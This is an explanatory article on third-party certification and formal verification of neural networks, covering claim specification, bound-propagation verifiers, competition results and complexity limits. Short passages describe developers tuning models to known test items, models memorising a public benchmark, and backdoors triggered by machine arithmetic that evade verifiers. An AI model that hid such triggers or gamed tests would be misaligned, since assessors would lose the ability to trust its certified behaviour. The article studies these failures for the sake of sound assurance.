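# What a third party can certify about a trained neural network

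## The parts of a certifiable claim

A certificate for a trained neural network is a statement by an outside party that a named model meets a stated claim, together with the evidence and conditions the statement rests on. The developer is the organisation that trained the network and wants others to accept the claim. The assessor is the outside party, independent of both developer and customer. The market for this work is young. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports more than 524 companies in British AI assurance, of which independent assessors are a fairly small part.

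*Controllable AI* (2026) contrasts a certificate, which states the conditions under which it can fail, with a benchmark score. A score records typical behavior on a fixed set of test questions, and a developer can tune a model to that set. A certificate's value lies largely in its failure conditions and the wording of its claim.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training and stay constant afterward. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of weights. For example, an image classifier turns the pixel values x into one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

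A large language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. One prompt can therefore lead to many responses, so a claim about what a language model answers is a claim about the probabilities of its responses.

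Anyone who holds the weights can compute the network's output for any input they choose, but they cannot tell from reading the weights what it will do on inputs they have not tried. The weights are not labeled with what they do, and Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which publishes a team's research on the inside of language models, opens with the admission that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Testing every input is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible prompts of twenty tokens.

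### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

Engineers and regulators had to vouch for other people's products long before neural networks, and they have a settled vocabulary for it, set out in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). Conformity assessment is the demonstration that an object meets specified requirements, and a specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated.

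The type of assessment depends on who performs it. A first-party assessment is done by the provider of the object or by someone whose work the provider controls, such as a hired consultant or outside testers directed by a developer. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a purchaser. Under the standard, regulators who act for consumers are also second parties. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

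Testing determines a characteristic of the object by a set procedure, as when an assessor runs a thousand prompts and counts the failures. Inspection examines the object to determine whether it conforms to requirements, and can rest on professional judgement where those requirements are general. An audit gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. In certification, a third party states, after a review and a decision, that the object meets the requirements; this step does not itself produce new findings about the object. The same statement from the developer is called a declaration, and neither statement is in itself a legal guarantee.

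Machine-learning researchers use some of these words differently. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" when the examiner may see the training data, and "certification" when the examiner may not and the two sides distrust each other. The word "certified" in a technical paper therefore does not necessarily mean that an independent body has issued a certificate.

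### What the claim has to contain

A claim about a network needs seven parts before anyone can certify it: the exact model, the property, the inputs, the quantifier, the confidence level, the assessor's access and the period of validity.

A product name is not enough to identify the exact model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the same weights can behave differently with another system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), content filter or set of tools. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report a possible example in *First, do NOHARM*. They ran NOHARM, their benchmark of 1,100 medical consultation tasks, mostly through programming interfaces. When they typed a subset of the cases into clinical AI products by hand, the results were worse than through the interfaces wherever they could compare them, although the tests took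 place some weeks apart.

The property needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For an image classifier, this can be a mathematical statement that the label must stay the same when the pixels change slightly. For medical advice, it requires a judge, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The choice of judge matters a great deal. Physicians rating clinical actions for NOHARM agreed closely on 95.5% of the clearly appropriate and clearly inappropriate ones. Language models judging harm agree much less. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a measurement of 0.042 for their agreement on absolute scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The rule for settling disagreements also affects the result. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted possible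 harms into five World Health Organization classes, from none to death. When two raters differed, the study kept the more severe label, which can only raise the recorded severity.

A claim can specify its inputs as an input region, a mathematically defined set over which the property must hold without exception, or as an input distribution, the probabilities with which inputs occur. This choice is linked to the quantifier, which can be all inputs, a share of them, or at least one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the standard form of the strictest version: for every x in the region X, the output f(x) must have the property ψ. The negation is that at least one x in X breaks ψ, which a single example can prove.

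A verifier is a program that tries to settle an all-inputs claim, and it returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Ordinary testing that reports "true" whenever it finds no failures is complete, as Szász and colleagues observe, because it passes every safe network. It is unsound because it also passes unsafe ones. Soundness matters more for a certificate, since a sound but incomplete verifier only leaves some true claims unproved. *FAME* (2026) gives the usual reason for incompleteness. The verifier encloses the possible outputs in a set somewhat larger than the real one, and when that larger set crosses the permitted limit, the verifier cannot determine whether the real outputs do.

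Claims about a share of inputs normally rest on a sample, so they need a confidence level, which is how often the statistical procedure gives a correct bound over repeated use. At 95%, one certificate in twenty may give a wrong bound even when the assessor makes no mistake.

The claim should also state what the assessor is allowed to see. The usual terms come from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the weights and internal computations and, in their definition, the freedom to train the model further, which can bring out dormant abilities. Grey-box access lies between the two. They add "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency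 to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit because the outputs are faithful to the system's behavior in practice. The outputs are faithful only if the assessor queries the same configuration that customers use. Casper and colleagues also consider black-box methods unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss.

Finally, the claim needs an end date or a condition that ends it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system, and they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. ISO/IEC 17000 provides for repeated assessment, which it calls surveillance, and for suspending or withdrawing the statement.

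### An example: dangerous medical advice

"This model does not give dangerous medical advice" has almost none of these parts. An assessor could turn it into at least four different claims.

| Kind of claim | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Every input | For every possible prompt, the system gives each response on list F with probability at most ε. |
| Failure rate | On cases from source D, at most 3% of answers carry potential for severe harm in the judgement of panel J, at 95% confidence. |
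| Procedure | Before release, the developer had physicians review the model's answers under protocol P and held back every version that failed. |
| Disposition | The model tends not to advise on matters beyond its competence, in new situations as well as in tests. |

The claim about every input needs a proof. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof of this kind and illustrates it with a public health chatbot. A general model generates a response y. A second "guide" model, trained only on text from the permitted subject, computes the response's probability G(y) without using the prompt. If the general model's probability exceeds the guide's by more than a set factor, the system discards the response and tries again, up to T times, and then abstains. For a response of N tokens and a strictness setting k, the probability that the system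 produces it is at most 2^(kN) × T × G(y). No prompt can raise this bound, because G(y) does not depend on the prompt. The guarantee covers the assembled system, not the general model on its own.

Emde and colleagues wanted to keep a chatbot from going off topic, for instance into tax fraud. Dangerous medical advice is harder to exclude because it is on topic. A safe dose and a fatal one may differ by one token, and a guide trained on medical text will probably give both a fair probability, so the bound is loose where it matters most. No one can list every dangerous response, so Emde and colleagues certify against a finite sample of forbidden ones. Their bound applies to each response separately, so a million forbidden wordings, each with a probability of at most one in a billion, could have a combined probability of one in a thousand. A system that always abstained would also satisfy the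 claim, although doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases.

To certify the failure-rate claim, the assessor needs a sample of cases, a judge and a count. Wu and colleagues took their cases from real electronic consultations between physicians and specialists at one academic medical center, and physicians rated 4,249 possible actions. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. An assessor who took "does not give dangerous advice" literally and counted only harmful recommendations would miss most of the severe errors. The rate also depends on the cases as well as the model, since all models performed worse when physicians changed clinically irrelevant details. Patients' questions are a different population of cases,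 and *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led study that found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to them unsafe. Wu and colleagues add that reviewing samples cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures.

An assessor can establish the procedure claim with existing audit methods, by examining records, conducting interviews and perhaps repeating some of the developer's tests. Brundage and colleagues give an example conclusion in which the auditor reproduced the company's evaluations and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". But if the physicians' protocol was weak, the claim can be true no matter how much dangerous advice the network gives.

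The disposition claim comes closest to what most people mean by the original sentence. Researchers call such a tendency a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models a propensity as a hidden quantity θ and gives each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. The chance of success is high when θ lies between the limits and falls away on both sides. It is proportional to σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), where σ is a curve rising smoothly from 0 to 1 and a sets how sharply the chance falls near the limits. One of the paper's four test propensities is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about. A medical model can have too much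 of it, but one with too little would withhold advice that patients need.

They estimate θ by finding the value that best explains a model's successes and failures, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks outside it. This is better evidence than the usual average over some prompts, which changes with the mix of prompts and does not separate tendency from ability. The evidence still comes from outputs, so two models that gave the same answers to every test item would receive the same θ, even if they behaved differently elsewhere.

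### Honest and dishonest developers

Much of this evidence is sound only if the developer is honest, though possibly mistaken. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who learns the contents of a black-box test can correct the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Keeping some questions secret helps reveal this kind of cheating. Wu and colleagues deliberately had two models memorise the public part of NOHARM, and both scored almost perfectly on that part but not on the private part. A model built to behave well on anything resembling a medical examination would be harder to expose.

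A proof about a network's ideal mathematical function may not hold for what the customer runs, which is slightly different. Szász and colleagues built networks containing backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when a secret trigger is present. The trigger was a feature of the computer running the network, such as the order in which it adds numbers. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable because each one examined the ideal function.

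Some guarantees protect the honest party more than the customer. *CertClaim* (2026) describes a test of whether a provider serves the model it names. Its certificate limits the chance of rejecting an honest provider, but detecting a substituted model depends on a further condition. Tan and colleagues allow for a dishonest developer but assume that the developer cannot forge the training data. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that audits able to rule out deliberate deception were not yet feasible.

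### Provable, estimable or not certifiable

These examples suggest three classes of claim. An assessor can prove some for every input in a stated set, can only estimate from samples, with a stated confidence, whether others hold, and has no available test for the rest. Only case-by-case testing can show whether real claims divide this way and where the claim that a model is aligned would fall.

A claim's class depends on more than its subject matter. Tan and colleagues hold that nobody can directly certify how well a model will perform on unseen data, because the true distribution of that data is unknown. They therefore certify a substitute, a measure of how stable the model's training error is under small changes to its weights. A developer can prove the value of this measure to an outsider without revealing the training data. The measure's link to performance on unseen data is an empirical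 correlation, which the proof does not cover.

The assessor's access can also change what can be certified, even when the wording of the claim stays the same. One example is the claim that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given image. An assessor with black-box access can test many such images and estimate how often the label changes. An assessor who has the weights can try to prove the claim.

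## Proving a property for every input in a region

A verifier checks whether f(x) has the property ψ for every x in a region X by searching for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. Verification tools report "SAT" if they find one and "UNSAT" if they can show that X contains none. The labels refer to whether any input satisfies the conditions for being a counterexample.

To show that no counterexample exists, a verifier computes bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the region. The difficulty is making those bounds tight enough to prove the property.

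### Properties that fit this form

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. The region contains every image x that differs from a given image x₀ by at most ε, often measured as the largest change to any one pixel value. If c is the correct label, the score f_c(x) must stay above the score f_j(x) for every other label j. A positive lower bound on each difference f_c(x) − f_j(x) over the region proves this. The proof covers only the region around x₀, so an assessor needs a separate proof for each image.

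Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe many other properties in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, their report on an annual contest between verifiers. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. Some of the company's properties are output limits, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the readings lie in certain ranges. Others require monotonicity, which means that the output must move in a consistent direction when an input rises.

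Safety rules for controllers also take this form. The region is a set of physical situations, and the property ψ excludes actions that would be dangerous in them. Engineers can often write these rules in physical units, which makes them easier to specify than most claims about images or text.

### Interval bounds

A layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds constants b and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

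Interval bound propagation carries a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every value through the network, one layer at a time. Let W⁺ hold the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The limits after the linear step are:

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The lower and upper limits swap in the W⁻ terms because increasing an input with a negative weight decreases the output. ReLU then maps [l′, u′] to [max(0, l′), max(0, u′)].

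A network with one input and two ReLU units shows how this works:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) for x in [−1, 1], and the claim to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6. The claim is true, because y is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Interval propagation puts ReLU(x) in [0, 1] and ReLU(x − 0.5) in [0, 0.5], which gives an upper limit on y of 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the claim, so the result is "unknown".

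The limit of 1 combines ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, with ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5. No single x does both, but interval propagation treats the two units as independent even though they share an input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives an example without ReLU. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the next layer adds the results. The sum is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but interval propagation gives [−4, 4]. These errors build up from layer to layer, so in deep networks the intervals usually become too wide to be useful unless the developer trained the network to keep them narrow.

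### Linear relaxation

The method called CROWN keeps track of shared inputs by enclosing each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input z has limits l < 0 < u, then for any slope λ from 0 to 1:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over [l, u]. The lower line passes through the origin and stays under the curve. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation, because its output is always z or always 0.

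CROWN starts at the output and works backward. To find an upper limit on the output, it replaces each unit with its upper line where the unit's coefficient is positive and with its lower line where the coefficient is negative. This leaves a linear function of the network's input, f(x) ≤ Ax + d. Its maximum over a box of inputs is easy to find by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if the coefficient is negative.

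In the example, ReLU(x) has the coefficient +1 and the upper line (x + 1)/2. ReLU(x − 0.5) has the coefficient −2 and the lower line λ(x − 0.5). Together they give:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2λ(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2λ)x + 0.5 + λ

Every slope gives a valid limit, but some give much tighter limits than others. With λ = 0 the limit is 1, the same as with intervals, and with λ = 1 it is 3. A refinement called α-CROWN improves the slopes step by step with gradient methods like those used in training. The best slope here is λ = 0.25, where x cancels out and the limit is 0.75, so no slope lets this relaxation prove that y is at most 0.6.

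### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough:

- For x from −1 to 0, both ReLU units output 0, so y = 0.
- For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x. With the slope λ = 0.5 for the other unit, y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The two parts cover the whole region, and y is at most 0.5 in both, which proves the claim. Intervals alone could also prove it, but they would need two cuts, for instance at 0.6 and 0.8. A verifier can often choose between a few bounds that are slow to compute and many that are fast.

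In larger networks, verifiers often split on a ReLU unit, with z ≥ 0 in one branch and z ≤ 0 in the other. In the example, this amounts to cutting the input interval in two. Deep inside a network, z depends on many inputs at once, and the condition z ≥ 0 no longer describes a smaller box. The method called β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier β. If g(x) is an upper limit on the output, then for any β ≥ 0:

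max of g(x) over the x in X with z ≥ 0 ≤ max of [g(x) + βz] over all x in X

The inequality holds because βz cannot be negative where z ≥ 0. The backward pass expresses the extra term in terms of the network's input, and the verifier tunes β along with the slopes. This lets the verifier bound thousands of branches in parallel on a graphics processor, instead of solving a separate linear optimisation problem for each one.

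Once a branch fixes the sign of every undecided unit, the network is linear in that branch and the verifier can check the property exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, though the number of branches can grow exponentially.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published the verifier Reluplex in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to ReLU units. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the first sound and complete verifiers for deep networks.

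Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, five outputs score the possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The researchers wrote ten properties, including one that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original checks took seconds to days and that some did not finish.

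The ACAS Xu benchmark now applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 claims. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 with a time limit of 116 seconds per claim. They proved 139 and disproved the other 47 by finding counterexamples.

### The 2025 verification competition

Seven verifiers completed VNN-COMP 2025. Each task, called an instance, combined a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and the teams fixed their settings before the final test sets became public. The regular track contained the 16 benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for, and nine others formed an extended track.

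A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for an "unknown", a timeout or a crash, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, for a maximum of 1,600 in the regular track.

The organisers usually did not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagreed, the organisers ran the proposed counterexample through the network, and if it broke the property, the tools that had reported a proof were wrong. A false proof could go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample, so there were probably more errors than were recorded.

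The networks ranged in size from about 100 weights, in a synthetic benchmark built to test the verifiers, to 138 million, in the image classifier VGGNet-16. They included fully connected and convolutional networks, image generators and small vision transformers, which use the same type of architecture as language models.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods described above. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, or 95.4%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Excluding one benchmark of very small networks, which supplied 40% of the instances, it settled 92.3%. The tool settled every instance in twelve of the sixteen benchmarks, but only 64.5% in one based on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. The winning team had proposed that benchmark and three others in the track.

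Difficulty depended on more than network size. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances for VGGNet-16 but only 62.5% of those for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights. The tasks were not equally hard. Some VGGNet-16 instances allowed changes to only a single pixel, and the transformer benchmark excluded instances that a simpler method could prove.

safeNLP, the benchmark with the very small networks, is the closest to the medical chatbot discussed earlier. Its designers took questions put to medical chatbots and questions asking whether a chatbot is a robot, then generated variants with the same meaning. A language model converted each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small classifier sorted the lists into two classes. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all the variants of a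 sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 claims and refuted 647. These proofs cover the classifier, which could act as a filter, but not the language model behind it. A box may also contain points that match no sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it.

### Wrong answers

A counterexample that breaks a property on one machine may narrowly fail to break it on another, because the machines round numbers differently. The organisers therefore published two sets of results. The official ranking accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on the organisers' machines with no tolerance, while the alternative ranking allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

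| Verifier, in official order | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
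| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

The counts are for the regular track. The proof and counterexample columns use the exact check, and the wrong-answer columns include counterexamples that a tool reported but did not supply.

The official scoring, which used the exact check, gave credit for some proofs that were almost certainly false. Each of the 50 instances in the SoundnessBench benchmark contains a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any reported proof probably points to a fault in the verifier. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The official scoring awarded points for all 30, while the scoring with tolerance counted them all as wrong.

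On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, the official results credit NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 instances. NNV won that benchmark under the official rules and scored zero on it under the alternative. Its developers had added a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. SobolBox tests sampled inputs and searches near the extreme outputs, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". What a "verified" result guarantees therefore depends on the verifier and the method it used, so a certificate needs to name both.

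### The 2026 results

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and a regular track of 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An AI-written verifier can compete with tools that specialists have developed for years, which makes it more important to check a verifier's results independently of its code.

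The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly inside the region. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample earns its points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised. Contradictory answers to a borderline instance can therefore both score. A new version of the specification language lets a property refer to several networks or to several runs of one network. This helps with monotonicity, which involves comparing the outputs for two inputs.

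### A controller for antibiotic doses

A verifier examines a single pass through a network, but many safety claims concern what happens over time. Sirman and colleagues address this problem for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated.

The network has five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units, and its one output is the next dose. The researchers trained it on records of 50 simulated patients who received a dose every 12 hours. They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, C_safe, however long the treatment lasts.

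In their model of the body, a dose D produces this concentration after a time t:

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates it, and V is the volume in which the drug spreads. The concentration peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). The peak is proportional to the dose, so it equals K × D for some constant K that depends on the patient. The claim about the network then takes a simple linear form. For every current concentration c from 0 to C_safe, the dose f(c) must satisfy:

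c + K × f(c) ≤ C_safe

The other four inputs may take any value in stated ranges, such as an age from 18 to 89 and a weight from 50 to 100 kg. A verifier called Marabou checks this property of the network.

Rocq, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs step by step, checks the rest of the proof, which is by induction on the number of doses. If the concentration is within the limit when the network chooses a dose, the new dose adds at most K × f(c). If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, the drug from earlier doses has passed its peak and can only decline. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. Marabou could not have proved this alone because it handles neither the exponential terms nor an unlimited number of doses.

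The theorem holds for a single-compartment model of the body, with constants supplied for each patient. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin exist, and they did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. The property sets only an upper limit, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it.

### What an assessor can recheck

Counterexamples are the easiest result to confirm. The assessor runs the network on the proposed input and checks the output, which requires only black-box access. A bare report of "UNSAT" gives the assessor nothing comparable to check. Running the same verifier again would probably reproduce any fault in it. A different verifier provides better evidence, but the two may share code. In the 2026 competition, for instance, α,β-CROWN and an educational tool called SuperSimple used the same library to calculate bounds.

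The assessor can also test the verifier on problems with known answers. Besides SoundnessBench, the 2025 competition included 100 networks that encode logical formulas, half of which can be satisfied. One verifier, SobolBox, gave 33 wrong answers on them. Such tests can expose a faulty verifier, but passing them does not show that a particular proof is right.

A proof certificate is a record from which a much simpler program can confirm a result without repeating the search. For branch and bound, the record could list the splits and, for each branch, the slopes and the values of β. In the worked example, it would contain the split at x = 0 and the slope 0.5 for the right-hand part. The checker would confirm that the parts cover the region, recalculate the limit in each and compare it with 0.6. The check would not rely on the program that chose the slopes, because any slope from 0 to 1 and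 any β ≥ 0 gives a valid limit. In a deeper network, the record would also have to include proof of the limits l and u of each unit, since the two lines depend on them. The checker also needs the network's weights. A proof with many branches needs a long record.

Omri Isac, Clark Barrett and colleagues published work on verifiers that produce proofs in 2022, and other groups have followed. Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "UNSAT" results as a longer-term goal for the competition. The vancomycin study did not have such proofs either. The researchers wrote their specification in a language called Vehicle, which passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an axiom, a statement Rocq accepts without proof, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole theorem. Sirman and colleagues propose having Vehicle produce full certificates, and point to SMTCoq, an existing tool that replays other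 solvers' results inside Rocq.

With a valid certificate, the assessor doesn't have to trust the verifier but must still trust the checker. The assessor also assumes that the deployed network uses the weights in the file and that the computer running it does arithmetic the way the proof assumes. The region and the property must match what the customer cares about, and for a controller, the model of the physical system must be accurate.

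Translation between tools can also introduce errors. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities (<), and the automatic translation of the dosing rule would have replaced them with weaker ones (≤), making the result unsound. Sirman and colleagues noticed the problem and rewrote the rule as two stronger ones, one covering concentrations up to 99% of the limit and the other requiring a negligible dose above that level. They then proved in Rocq that the two together imply the original rule.

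## Where proof stops: model size, deployed arithmetic and missing specifications

The largest network in the 2025 verification competition had 138 million weights, while large language models have billions. Even a much faster verifier would leave two problems unsolved. Verifiers model the network as calculating with exact real numbers, but computers round the results of their calculations. The property to be proved must also be stated mathematically, and nobody has written such a statement for "harmful" or "honest".

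### Worst-case difficulty

The 2017 Reluplex paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by translating logical formulas into networks. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. No one knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

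A simple version of the translation uses inputs a, b and c between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "a or not b or c" becomes:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

This equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a) for each variable, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when the variable is exactly 0 or 1. The output is the sum of all these terms. With m clauses and n variables, it reaches m + n/2 only if some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m + n/2 could also decide quickly whether any such formula has an assignment that makes every clause true.

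A counterexample is easy to check, but a proof that none exists may not be. If a widely held conjecture is correct, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof in any format, so the record an assessor would recheck for those properties must be long.

Transformers add the difficulty that a text can have any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and, in this case, accept or reject it. They asked whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. Many safety checks reduce to this question. For example, to verify that an encoder accepts only messages in which a permitted value follows every key, a program can look for an accepted message that breaks the rule.

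They proved that the question is undecidable for some idealised encoders, which means that no program can answer it correctly for all of them, however long it runs. These encoders calculate with unlimited precision and attend only to the highest-scoring positions. The question stays undecidable even if precision is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

Real computers use a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable but very hard. Sälzer and colleagues place it in NEXPTIME for common designs, meaning a program can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the problem's size. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies unique-hard attention, in which each position draws on exactly one other position, and shows that the question is then EXPSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems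 solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it needs double exponential time in the worst case.

Their proof shows how a fairly small transformer can count to 2^(2^N), a number with 309 digits when N = 10. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be about 2^(2^N) tokens long, so a counterexample may exist but be too long for anyone to write down.

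| Network | Inputs | Difficulty of deciding whether a counterexample exists |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | A region of numbers | NP-complete |
| Idealised encoder, unlimited or logarithmic precision | Text of any length | Undecidable |
| Idealised encoder | Text of at most n tokens | NP-complete if n itself counts as the problem's size, NEXPTIME-complete if only the number of digits in n does |
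| Encoder with fixed-width arithmetic | Text of any length | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard in general; in NEXPTIME if the position signals repeat periodically |
| Transformer with unique-hard attention | Text of any length | EXPSPACE-complete |

The last two rows rest on different models of attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues use one that can hide earlier or later tokens and has a rule for breaking ties.

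### What the results mean for one network

These results describe whole classes of networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. The ACAS Xu claims are instances of an NP-complete problem, yet verifiers can now settle all of them. Undecidability does not apply to a single question about a single network, because that question has a correct answer even if no general method finds it. A language model with a maximum text length has finitely many inputs, so the question is decidable in principle.

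Sälzer and colleagues' result excludes only a fully automatic verifier that is both sound and complete for every encoder in the class, and they add that it does not exclude incomplete methods. The worst cases still matter to an assessor who does not trust the developer, because the translation from logical formulas shows that someone can deliberately build a network that is hard to verify.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier with only black-box access to a model may have to try every input. If it skipped one text, it could not distinguish a safe model from one that failed only on that text. Trying every text is infeasible for a language model, so a proof covering all inputs requires either the weights or a set of inputs small enough to test in full.

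### Proofs about transformers

Attention is hard to bound because of a function called softmax. For each token, the transformer computes a score for every token it can draw on and turns the scores s₁ to s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

Each softmax weight depends on every score. Earlier verifiers replaced softmax with a looser approximation, much as CROWN replaces a ReLU unit with two straight lines.

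*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the problem exactly. Suppose the verifier has a lower and an upper limit for each score and needs the minimum of c₁a₁ + … + c_Ka_K, where the numbers c come from the later layers. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves this sum in only one direction, so the minimum occurs when every score is at one of its limits.

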